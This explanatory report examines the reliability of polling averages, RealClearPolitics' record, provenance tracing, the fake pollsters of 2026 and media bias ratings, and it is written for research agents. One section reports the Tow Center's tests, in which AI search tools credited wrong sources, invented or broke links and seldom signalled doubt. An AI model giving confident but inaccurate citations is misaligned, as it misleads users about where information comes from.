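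An agent that researches the dispute on RealClearPolling's site will find links to articles defending it. The site's page for that race, *2024 National*, links to Puzder's article and to those by Racket News and the *Washington Examiner*. These articles aren't independent of each other, since the *Examiner* relies on Racket News for part of its case. The page also links to the *Times* article, but under the title "Why Many Were Correct in Thinking Trump Would Run Away With Electoral College," whereas the headline Puzder quotes is "Why the Right Thinks Trump Is Running Away With the Race."

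### The removal from Wikipedia

On October 11, 2024, Wikipedia editors removed RealClearPolitics from the table of main polling averages on the page for national polls of the 2024 election. According to Racket News, they had decided the site had a "strong Republican bias" that made it "suspect." One editor wrote that pollsters should have "a pretty spotless reputation" and recommended leaving RealClearPolitics out. Editors put it back after the election.

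Racket News sides with RealClearPolitics, and the few remarks it quotes from the editors' discussion don't show how strong the opposing arguments were. If the quotations are representative, the editors decided what to do with the site's figures based on a charge against its reputation. The remark about pollsters also doesn't apply, because the site was averaging other firms' polls. A better argument for removal would have been that RealClearPolitics has no published rule for choosing polls, but anyone making that argument should also compare the polls it included with those it left out.

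Racket News overstates the consequences in saying that the removal made polls favourable to Trump hard to detect. The polls were still on the page, and the effect on the table's average was small. By McIntyre's own estimate, the site was a point or a point and a half more favourable to Trump than its rivals. Removing one of six averages that differs from the others by that much moves the mean by about a quarter of a point at most. In the final figures, Harris's mean lead was 0.7 points with RealClearPolitics and 0.9 without it.

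The editors could have kept the row and added a note that the site doesn't weight its polls. Readers would then have seen both the disagreement and a likely reason for it.

### The record from 2016 to 2026

RealClearPolling's final averages for 2016 and 2020 come from its own site. The 2025 figures come from Draeger (2025), *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*, an analysis for the site. The 2026 figures come from Verasight, which has an interest in the comparison because it was promoting polls that used its own data. Leads are the Democrat's, and a plus sign in the last two columns means the average overstated the Democrat's margin.

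| Contest | Site's final average | Result | Site's signed error | Rivals' signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2016 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +1.1 | – |
| President, 2020 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 (mean of aggregators, this site included) |
| President, 2024 | +0.1 | −1.5 | +1.6 | Decision Desk HQ +1.5, Cook Political Report +2.4, Silver Bulletin +2.5, FiveThirtyEight +2.7 |
| New Jersey governor, 2025 | +3.3 | +13 | −9.7 | – |
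| Virginia governor, 2025 | +10.2 | +15.2 | −5.0 | – |
| National House vote, 2026 | +8.8 | +13.2 | −4.4 | Silver Bulletin −4.4, FiftyPlusOne −4.5 |

The results for 2025 and 2026 come from nearly complete counts. Morris expected the Democrats' final lead in the 2026 House vote to be about 14 points, which would increase all three errors for that year equally.

The site, which some people know as a Republican site, overstated the Democrat's support in all three presidential elections. Most pollsters made the same error, and the site's average was usually a little closer to the result. The *Washington Examiner* credits the site with an especially good record when Trump is on the ballot. An average that was always a point more favorable to Republicans than its rivals would have the same record, because the polls overstated the Democrats in those elections.

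Comparing RealClearPolitics with Decision Desk HQ helps explain where that point comes from. Decision Desk HQ also leaves house effects in, but its editors exclude almost no polls. In 2024 its final national average was a tie, 0.1 points better for Trump than RealClearPolitics' figure. The gap between RealClearPolitics and the more elaborate averages therefore seems to come from leaving polls uncorrected. If RealClearPolitics' editors were also choosing polls to help Trump, the effect doesn't show in its final figure.

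The choice of polls could matter more in state races, and the evidence there is less favourable. Split Ticket found that late polls in the 2022 Senate races hurt the site's averages more than FiveThirtyEight's. According to Draeger, the site missed by an average of 1.8 points in the 2024 swing states, and its largest miss was 2.7 points, in Arizona.

Draeger notes that no poll in New Jersey had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, ahead by more than 7 points. An average built from her single best poll would still have missed by 6, so the choice of polls can explain at most 3.7 points of the 9.7-point miss. This assumes that Draeger counted every public poll, not just the ones the site had listed. Draeger's main explanation was a late swing caused by a government shutdown. Trump's net approval fell from −6.7 to −11 in the week before the vote. Draeger also warned that samples that had worked in 2024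 would fail in elections without Trump on the ballot, and the midterms a year later seemed to bear this out.

An agent researching the 2026 elections might easily find Stevenson's *Newsweek* list of the biggest polling misses, which uses only RealClearPolitics' averages. In the Texas governor's race, the site's average had the Republican, Greg Abbott, ahead by 2.3 points, but the Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, won by 7.1. In the South Carolina Senate race, it again had the wrong leader and missed by 7 points. The average error for eight races on the list is −7.5.

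*Newsweek* picked its races because the misses were large. Keeter's review, which drew on three sites' averages, gives a fairer sample. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) reports that the average miss over the review's 27 races was about 4 points. An agent that treated the *Newsweek* races as typical would nearly double its estimate of RealClearPolitics' error. It might also blame the site for a miss that its rivals shared, as the national figures show.

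### Why one election is close to one observation

In 23 of Keeter's 27 races, the Democrat beat the polling average by at least 2 points. In Pennsylvania, one of the exceptions, the polls overstated Governor Josh Shapiro's margin by a little under 3 points. If the direction of each miss were an independent coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 23 to 4 would occur about once in 3,000 elections. But the errors weren't independent, because pollsters in different states made the same mistakes.

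This reduces how much 27 races can reveal. If a share ρ of the variance in the errors is common to all n races, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When half the variance is common, 27 races are worth 1.9, and when four fifths is common, they are worth 1.2.

RealClearPolitics' record is very short when counted by election. If New Jersey and Virginia count as one election, the table contains five, with a mean signed error of −1.3 points and a standard error of about 2. Those figures are compatible with no steady error, or with one that favours either party by a point or two.

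Waiting for more elections won't help much. The signed errors of national polls in the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024 have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Detecting a steady 1-point error at two standard errors would therefore take about 28 presidential elections, or more than a century. Comparing an aggregator with its rivals in the same race shows much sooner whether it differs from them, because their shared error cancels. Measuring how far off they all were still requires the election result.

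In 2024, the site's average would have looked good whether its editors had deliberately favoured Trump or had merely left Republican-aligned polls uncorrected. In 2026, its national figure matched two rivals' almost exactly, so we can infer very little about its editors from the miss. Neither year settles the charge, but the figures are consistent with a site whose simple rules let Republican-leaning polls count in full. They give less support to the claim that it seeks out such polls. That claim remains unresolved for state races, where nobody has published a full comparison of the polls it used and those it left out.

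Voters also read too much into a few elections. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of *The Atlantic* on an example from 2026. Polls had underestimated Trump by about 3 points in both 2016 and 2024, so Democrats braced for disappointment, but this time the polls underestimated the Democrats.

### Whether a pollster's reputation predicts its error

Racket News complains that aggregators mark down firms with a Republican reputation but not polls by CNN, the *Washington Post* or the *Times* and Siena, outlets it considers just as partisan. Stevenson's ranking of pollsters in six close 2026 Senate races allows a small test of both reputations. The signed errors below come from the margins it reports, and the last column uses only the three states that all four firms polled.

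| Pollster | Races | Average miss | Mean signed error | Iowa, Kansas and Ohio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* with Siena | 6 | 2.1 | about −2.0 | about −1.3 |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.4 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| YouGov | 5 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.9 | −4.9 | −5.1 |

The *Times* polls understated the Democrats by about 2 points and had the smallest average error. If they had carried a liberal lean from the paper's opinion pages, they should have overstated the Democrats. A larger shared error could still have hidden a small tilt, but an aggregator that gave the *Times* polls less weight for being partisan would have made its own average worse.

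InsiderAdvantage fits its Republican reputation better, since its figures were the most Republican of the four. But YouGov, which has no such reputation, missed in the same direction by most of the same amount. Every miss of more than 5 points in the ranking, including Emerson's, understated the Democrat.

A pollster's reputation can quickly go out of date. In 2024 AtlasIntel's final national poll had Trump ahead by 1 point when most others had Harris ahead or a tie, and McIntyre named it alongside Trafalgar and InsiderAdvantage as a firm whose polls the *Times* discounts. In 2026 it had the most Democratic figures of the four. An agent that moved AtlasIntel's polls a point towards the Democrats to correct for a Republican lean would have made them less accurate in five of the six races.

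National polls show a similar mixture. Rothschild reports that AtlasIntel ranked final House polls against its own projection of the result and put itself first. The top five also included Change Research, which works for Democratic campaigns, and RMG Research, whose founder earlier started Rasmussen Reports.

A modest link between reputation and error could still exist, since the data cover so few firms and only one election. The 1.6-point gap between InsiderAdvantage and YouGov in the last column is close to the 1.4-point gap between Republican-aligned firms and the rest in October 2024. A gap of that size would justify a small correction when such firms supply much of an average, but it is much smaller than the roughly 4 points by which the polls as a whole missed in 2026.

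## Provenance: tracing a figure back to its origins

Correcting for a pollster's lean makes sense only if the pollster interviewed real people. In August 2026, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass's campaign shared a poll that had her about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. A supposed polling firm, Median Strategies, had made it up. The campaign defended itself by saying the poll "was reported on by multiple news outlets," according to Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*.

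Those outlets had all taken their numbers from Median, so their stories added no evidence that the poll was real. A research agent makes the same mistake by counting one polling average found on five pages as five confirmations. To avoid this, it needs the figure's provenance, the record of where the figure came from and what people or programs did to it.

### Six results, two origins

Suppose an agent searches for the state of a Senate race and finds six results:

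| Result | Figure | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Polling average | Republican +1 | Five polls |
| Newspaper article | Republican +1 | The polling average |
| Copy of that article on a news portal | Republican +1 | The newspaper |
| Encyclopedia article | Republican +1 | The newspaper |
| University poll | Democrat +5 | The university's own interviews |
| Local TV story | Democrat +5 | The university poll |

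To see how many of these are independent, the agent follows each figure back through links and credit lines, and draws an arrow from every copy to the page it copied:

- news portal → newspaper → polling average
- encyclopedia → newspaper → polling average
- TV story → university poll

Only the polling average and the university poll have no arrow leading away from them, so the agent has two independent sources. They shouldn't count equally, because the polling average already combines five polls.

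| What the agent averages | Result |
|---|---|
| All six search results | Democrat +1 |
| The two independent sources | Democrat +2 |
| The six underlying polls | Tie |

If the polls are equally good, the tie is the best estimate. Removing the copies and weighting the two remaining sources equally gives a worse estimate here than leaving the copies in, so the agent has to trace the figure all the way back to the polls.

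The agent also has to check whether the site's average already includes the university's poll. Once the site adds that poll, its average becomes a tie. An agent that then averaged the site's figure with the university's would count the poll twice and get Democrat +2.5.

Prediction markets can cause the same double counting. After Median's poll came out, Kalshi's contract on Bass rose from about 63 cents to about 65. The change was small, but an agent that cited the higher price in support of the poll would be using the poll to confirm itself. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, David Crowley was a long shot in both the polls and the markets, and he won. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) quotes a strategist for Crowley who thinks the markets are "just reacting belatedly to public information, like polls and news stories."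 Kalshi disputes this and describes its markets as a filter for misinformation.

Sources that didn't copy each other can still share an error. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), republished from the *New York Times*, reports that the last eight public polls of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary had Abdul El-Sayed ahead by double digits. He won by about a point. By tracing provenance, an agent can learn that it has eight polls instead of one, but it can't rule out an error they share.

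### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Many pages don't credit their sources. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying from the content alone. A question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so sites that give the same wrong answer probably got it from the same place, whereas sites that agree on the correct answer may have found it separately.

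In one example, five sites list where five computer scientists work. Only Site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 added an error of its own.

| Scientist | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
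| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because Site 3's mistakes each receive three votes.

The method begins with the odds that one of two sites copied from the other, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each item that both sites list. Let ε be the chance that a site working alone gets an item wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copying site copied any given item. The ratios are:

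| What the two sites have | Likelihood ratio | If ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | (cn + ε − cε) / ε | 40.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

With these illustrative values, a shared mistake is far stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose the starting probability of copying is 20%, or odds of 0.25. Sites 3 and 4 share two correct answers and three wrong ones, so the odds become 0.25 × 1.2² × 40.2³, or more than 23,000 to 1. Sites 1 and 2 share three correct answers and differ on two, so the odds become 0.25 × 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.017, which is a probability of about 2%.

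Using the ratios requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires discounting the copies. Dong and colleagues' program therefore starts with a provisional set of answers, estimates which sites copied from which, recounts the votes with less weight on the copies, and repeats. In the example, ignoring Sites 4 and 5 gives the right answer for four scientists and leaves a three-way tie for Carey. The program then uses Site 1's answer for Carey because that site has the best record on the other four.

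Copying sites may check some items independently, so the method reduces their votes instead of cancelling them. If a site copied from d others, its vote is worth (1 − c)ᵈ. In the Senate example, with c at 0.8, each copy is worth 0.2 votes. The four results with the Republican ahead then total 1.6 votes, and the two with the Democrat ahead total 1.2.

A blog post by the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies misnamed the fake firm Median Strategies as "Meridian Strategies" and said its Wisconsin poll covered a Senate primary rather than the primary for governor. If another article made both mistakes, an agent could be nearly certain that it drew on that post or shared a source with it. Two articles that both name the firm correctly give almost no evidence of copying.

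A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when it is easy to make. If an item has only two plausible wrong answers, the likelihood ratio falls from about 40 to about 8. Software can also create false signs of copying. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues point out in *Fusing Data with Correlations* that programs that extract data from web pages add their own errors. An agent that misreads the same kind of table on two sites might conclude that one site copied the other.

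### A record of how an average was made

Aggregators could save agents much of this detective work by publishing where their figures come from in a standard form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has had a vocabulary for this, called PROV, since 2013. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), an entity is a thing such as a dataset or a web page, and an activity is a process that uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so research agents are included. A plan is a procedure that someone followed. A polling average fits these terms fairly easily:

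| Activity | Agent | Plan | Entity produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing voters | The pollster, acting for a sponsor | Questionnaire and sampling method | A poll result |
| Choosing polls | The site's editors | Inclusion rule | The list of admitted polls |
| Averaging | The site's software | Weights and adjustments | The average at 9 a.m. on October 20 |
| Answering a question | The research agent | Its instructions | An answer that cites the average |

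The time in the third row matters because PROV treats every version of a changing web page as a separate entity. The average at 9 a.m. and the average at noon have different histories even if they appear at the same address. The full record can also be traced forwards, so if a poll turns out to be fake, a program can list every average and answer that used it.

A dishonest pollster could still fill in every field of a PROV record with false information. *The PROV Data Model*, the documentation for a software library that implements the standard, explains that a record captures someone's account of what happened, and that two people can validly record conflicting accounts.

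A research agent doesn't need the whole standard. For each aggregate it uses, it should record:

- the inputs, with a link to each pollster's own release, so that a reader can run a leave-out test;
- the dates of the interviews, which help show whether two averages contain the same poll;
- the sponsor of each input;
- the inclusion rule, or the fact that the site hasn't published one;
- the weights and any adjustments to the polls;
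- the time of access, ideally with a saved copy of the page.

The agent should also keep a record for each page it read but didn't cite, because Amani and colleagues' results suggest that a figure in the answer may come from one of these pages.

Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a publisher attaches a digital signature to a file. Software can then check who holds the signing certificate and whether anyone has altered the file since. This check would expose a doctored chart presented as the work of a well-known aggregator. It would not show that the aggregator chose its polls fairly or that a pollster had interviewed anyone, because a firm can put a valid signature on invented numbers.

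### How well AI search tools find the original

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to its source. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 news publishers, gave each excerpt to eight tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

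The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its answers contained any sign of doubt. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers contained invented or broken links.

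Even when a tool found the right text, it sometimes cited a copy. Perplexity Pro linked to copies on other sites for three of ten excerpts from the *Texas Tribune*, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

A copy can lose or change details that an agent needs. In October 2026 the *Washington Post* published a column by its polling editor about a second fake pollster. Jewish World Review republished the column (Clement, 2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*) but dated it September 22, about a month before the events it describes. An agent that relied on this date would conclude that newspapers kept using the firm's polls for weeks after the firm was exposed.

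The failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The researchers tried each excerpt only once per tool, and the companies have since released much stronger models. The EBU's test a few months later used a different task, so comparing the two can't show how fast the tools improved. Tracing a polling figure is also harder in one respect than identifying an article, because a phrase like "ahead by 2 points" appears on thousands of pages, many about other races, while a long quotation may appear on only a handful.

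### Invented polls in 2026

Median Strategies released polls in August on the Los Angeles mayor's race and the contests for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada. The man behind it, a 21-year-old recent graduate, called it a "short-term social experiment" on how fast false figures would spread. The Los Angeles poll fooled the *California Post* and several local television and radio stations, according to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). Social media accounts that collect polls also shared the numbers.

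The major aggregators excluded Median. The *New York Times* rejected its polls because Median hadn't disclosed who was behind them or how it had conducted them. FiftyPlusOne asked where Median had got its list of voters and which company had carried out part of the survey, but Median didn't reply. Median admitted the hoax after a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked to speak with its pollster.

Wedgewood Polls was much better prepared. It appeared in June and published results for four months. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *Times* cited about 15 of Wedgewood's polls and that Politico, MS NOW and *Newsweek* also used them. The polls also entered the averages of Silver Bulletin, FiftyPlusOne and, according to *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026), Decision Desk HQ.

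Both the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne had questioned Wedgewood before accepting its polls. Wedgewood answered their questions about its staff, methods and funding, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the people the firm had named had worked for other pollsters. An analyst at the aggregator VoteHub donated towards a Wedgewood poll of Nebraska, which the firm later said was its only real poll.

The fake polls may have ended Mallory McMorrow's campaign in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation'* that she blamed a late-June Wedgewood poll that put her support in single digits. Her donations dried up, reporters began asking about her leaving the race, and she withdrew before the primary. Other polls may have contributed, and nobody can say how she would have done if Wedgewood hadn't existed.

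The Public Sentiment Institute (TPSI) interviewed voters but changed some of their answers. In its survey of Florida's Republican primary for governor, Jay Collins had support in the 20s. TPSI thought this was too high, so it reassigned some of his supporters to James Fishback. According to Morris (2026), Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%, so the change made a roughly accurate figure for Collins less accurate.

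FiftyPlusOne found in campaign spending records that on June 9 Fishback's campaign paid TPSI $1,575 for polling. The firm released a poll of the race the next day and another on June 30, and didn't mention a sponsor for either. The payment doesn't prove that the campaign bought those particular polls, but it was enough to raise doubts about the firm's independence. FiftyPlusOne also found a similar payment to the head of Patriot Polling, which released a poll of the same primary 12 days later.

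### Which checks would have caught them

Asking who ran the firm was enough to stop Median but not Wedgewood, because a fraudster can prepare answers. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, admitted in August that Median could have passed her checks by giving plausible answers to her questions. Morris warned the same month that AI tools had made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and detailed results.

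RealClearPolitics kept both fake firms out. Its director of polling aggregation told the *Washington Post* that Wedgewood had no track record, no list of staff, no social media history and a website that looked like a placeholder. RealClearPolitics, which critics accuse of choosing polls badly, chose better here than several of its rivals. But its criteria would also exclude an honest new firm, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a place in its averages, so its editors have plenty of discretion. Decision Desk HQ's more open policy limits that discretion but lets in anyone who can write a convincing description of a poll's methods.

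FiftyPlusOne eventually exposed the pollster Wedgewood by examining its raw data. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, explain that they had received a tip with evidence and were also suspicious of a Mississippi Senate poll released hours after a prominent forecaster changed its rating of the race. Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, a company that recruits people online to take surveys, so FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews in the same state and compared the results with Wedgewood's data.

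| | Wedgewood's file | FiftyPlusOne's survey |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black respondents before weighting | 67% and 31% | 48% and 48% |
| Respondent numbers | Nine digits, no hyphens | Nine or ten digits, about half starting with a hyphen |
| Interview numbers | Unrelated to the time of completion | Rose with the time of completion |

Mississippi's population is around 60% white and 37% Black, so Wedgewood's sample looked more representative than the real sample, and cheap online samples are rarely that representative. The identification numbers were stronger evidence, because Pollfish confirmed how its system produces them and another pollster's file showed the normal pattern. Wedgewood confessed when FiftyPlusOne asked for comment.

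Few research agents could run this test, which took money and access to raw data. But an agent can check whether a polling firm has named staff, earlier polls and payments from campaigns, and compare which polls different aggregators include. Someone who compared the *Times* with RealClearPolitics in September would have found Wedgewood in only one of them. That would have been a good reason to recompute the average without the firm, though it would not have shown fraud by itself.

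Clement found that pollsters who didn't name their staff on their websites had supplied 14% of the polls the *Times* tracked for the national House vote and competitive Senate races. If their results differed from everyone else's by 5 points, removing them would move a simple average by 0.7 points. Anonymity doesn't prove fraud. Quantus Insights, one of the anonymous firms, added the names and photos of five people to its site within a week. Another, SoCal Strategies, took its website and social media account offline after the *Post* asked it for comment.

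Comparing a suspicious poll with other polls doesn't work well against a careful fraudster. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that Median had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin. She lost to Crowley by half a point, but the figure didn't look absurd at the time because real polls also had her ahead by double digits. An invented number based on existing polls is in effect a copy of them, so it hardly moves the average but makes it look better supported than it is.

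An agent should try to open the pollster's own release for any figure that matters. Radcliffe recommends that social media accounts link to their sources instead of posting screenshots. A link wouldn't have exposed Median or Wedgewood, which both had websites, but it would have let readers look for the missing names and methods.

### Where the trail breaks off

Some of the information an agent needs is behind a paywall or sign-up form. FiftyPlusOne's account of the Wedgewood investigation was open to everyone at first, but about four hours later readers needed a free subscription to get past the introduction. An agent that opened it after that could have reported the confession but not the evidence about the identification numbers.

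The introduction also changed, first giving October 19 as the date when Wedgewood shared its raw data. In the later version, Radcliffe and colleagues gave October 15. October 15 is probably right, because FiftyPlusOne saw the data before commissioning its own survey, which took four days of interviews, and published on October 20. Two agents could therefore quote the same web address correctly but give different dates.

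Unpublished weights are a more serious obstacle. In a weighted average, the s in the leave-out formula is the disputed polls' share of the total weight, which an agent can't calculate from a list of polls alone. The agent can compute a plain average with and without those polls, but removing them may change the site's own figure by a different amount. If the site doesn't adjust its polls, its average must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the invented Senate race with six polls, that range runs from Republican +3 to Democrat +4, which is too wide to be much use.

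Averages also change after someone has cited them, because sites remove polls as well as add them. The *Times*, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne all removed Wedgewood's polls once it confessed. Suppose ten polls had put a Democrat ahead by an average of 2 points, and one of them, showing a 9-point lead, was invented. Removing it lowers the average to 1.2. If the site also corrects its old charts, an answer that accurately cited the 2-point lead in September will seem wrong to anyone who follows the link in November.

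Aggregators don't all handle old polls the same way, and one site may treat two firms differently. FiftyPlusOne deleted TPSI's polls but kept Patriot Polling's, relabelled as partisan, because they help explain what its averages showed at the time. A reader would need the time of access and a saved copy of the page to find out why an agent's figure no longer matches the site.

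## What AI search systems cite, and the ratings used to judge them

In several audits, AI search systems cited more news outlets on the political left than on the right. Researchers collect thousands of answers and look up the political lean of each outlet cited. Many take the lean from a bias rating, which is itself an aggregate, because a rater samples articles, scores them and averages the scores. Errors in the ratings can therefore look like bias in the AI systems.

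### How two raters work

AllSides scores outlets from −6 (left) to +6 (right) and labels scores from −0.99 to +0.99 Center. In its fullest reviews, six to nine people from the left, center and right read an outlet's homepage and recent articles, discuss them and each give a score. In its blind surveys, ordinary Americans rate articles without knowing who published them. Some outlets' ratings come from a single reviewer. AllSides lists the methods behind each rating and its confidence in the result, so an agent that quotes a rating can check both.

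AllSides gives each political group on a panel equal weight, regardless of its size. According to its *Editorial Philosophy*, it averages the scores within each group and then averages the three results. If four reviewers on the left give an outlet +3, one in the center gives +2 and two on the right give +1, the plain mean is +2.3 but the panel's score is +2.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, uses a scale from −10 to +10. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, an outlet's score is

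0.35 × economics + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × news reporting + 0.15 × editorials.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates outlets that score between −1.9 and +1.9 as Least Biased, and those that score from 2 to 4.9 on either side of zero as Left-Center or Right-Center. In MBFC's example, an outlet gets −2.5 for economics, −7.5 for social values, −5 for reporting and 0 for editorials. Its weighted total is −4.25, and 3.5 of those points come from the economic and social policies it favours. Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor has the final say.

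AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) also define the middle differently. AllSides aims to capture "the average judgment of all Americans," so its zero should move with public opinion. MBFC defines zero by policy positions, such as support for a mixed economy. MBFC's *About This Data* puts the average of all its ratings at +1.0, so an engine that picked rated outlets at random would appear to lean slightly right on its scale.

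MBFC rates accuracy, which AllSides doesn't, and also publishes a credibility rating that combines factual reporting with bias, traffic and age. Two outlets with the same factual rating can therefore get different credibility labels. A ten-year-old site with medium traffic and a Mostly Factual rating gets 7 points (High Credibility) if MBFC rates it Least Biased, but 5 points (Medium) if MBFC rates it Left or Right. If a study used this score and found that an engine cites credible outlets and avoids partisan ones, the two findings would partly overlap because the score already includes bias. MBFC penalizes Left and Right outlets equally, so the penalty can't create a lean to the left by itself.

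MBFC takes 70% of a pollster's bias score from Silver Bulletin's figures and determines the pollster's factual rating from Silver Bulletin's letter grades, so the two sites' ratings of pollsters aren't independent.

### Who disputes the ratings, and how far raters agree

*Bias Busters* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review article, quotes Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, comparing some rating organisations to "a referee in a game that has very few rules." The article also reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to companies such as *Newsweek*, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. AllSides rates its clients' outlets, which is a conflict of interest, although the article describes no case of a client getting a better rating. An expert quoted by Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, thought that accountability, reliability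 and resources would better show which outlets are best.

Critics also fault MBFC's methods, but Wikipedia's *Media Bias/Fact Check* cites studies in which MBFC's ratings agreed closely with those of NewsGuard and other assessors. In *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), researchers scored 15 articles from each of several outlets by hand. Their average scores correlated at 0.92 with MBFC's ratings and 0.95 with those of Ad Fontes, another rater. *Are There Echo Chambers in the US News Ecosystem?* (2024) found a much weaker correlation, 0.45, between AllSides' ratings and those of a 2005 study. Judging by the reported p-value, that comparison covered only about 37 outlets, and the slant of some had probably changed in two decades.

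A high correlation means that raters put outlets in a similar order from left to right, but they can still disagree about where the center is. If one rater scored every outlet two points further right than another rater did, the correlation would still be perfect. The two could then disagree about whether an AI system's citations lean left.

Language models can supply more ratings, but these may not be independent of existing ones. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that ChatGPT's scores for articles broadly matched AllSides' labels for their publishers. ChatGPT may have learned those labels, or opinions based on them, from its training data. The extra ratings are still useful for filling gaps. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), MBFC had rated only 951 of 3,082 British and American outlets, and GPT-4o supplied another 307 ratings. The rated outlets, though still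 a minority, accounted for 72% of the search results.

### Three ratings of RealClearPolitics

AllSides and MBFC give RealClearPolitics different labels, partly because they rate different things.

| What the rater judged | Rater | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The links on the homepage | AllSides | Center (+0.17 out of 6) |
| The site's original articles | AllSides | Lean Right |
| The site as a whole | MBFC | Right-Center (+3.4 out of 10) |
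| RealClearPolling, the sister site for polls | MBFC | Least Biased (+1.3 out of 10) |

The raters describe the links in similar terms. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Real Clear Politics* says slightly more come from the right but both sides are represented. On AllSides' six-person panel in February 2025, reviewers from the left and center also noticed a slight preference for the right, while a reviewer from the right found the selection balanced. AllSides rates the site Center, while MBFC rates it Right-Center and gives the imbalance as its main reason, though it also faults the site's original writing.

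Some of MBFC's evidence is old. It updated the page in July 2026, but its example of slanted writing is an article about Governor Jerry Brown of California, who left office in January 2019.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *RealClearPolling* explains that the polling site gets a better rating because it publishes polls without news or commentary. That is a sensible reason to rate it separately, but it doesn't address the complaint that editors choose polls that favour Republicans. An agent could accurately report that Media Bias/Fact Check considers RealClearPolling "least biased" and leave a reader thinking someone had checked the choice of polls.

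### Four audits of citations and mentions

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used data from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. The data cover 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. The models made 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang inferred each outlet's political lean from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its articles.

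| Company | Left | Center | Right | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Yang's text has the center figures for Google and Perplexity reversed, but the three shares add up to about 100% only in the order above.

AI search systems almost never cite outlets on the right, but the size of the lean depends on how outlets are scored. This scoring counts *The Guardian*, which AllSides rates Left, as center, along with the *New York Times* and CNN. If the *Times* and CNN counted as left, Perplexity's left share would rise from 23.6% to 26.9%. Some other outlets' scores probably exaggerate the lean. More than a quarter of OpenAI's "left" citations went to Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian site RBC. Americans who share *El País* may mostly be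 Democrats, but that is a poor guide to where the paper stands in Spanish politics.

In 1,534 pairs where both answers cited news, neither the political lean nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected which answer users preferred. Companies that train their systems on such preferences would therefore have little reason to change which outlets the systems cite.

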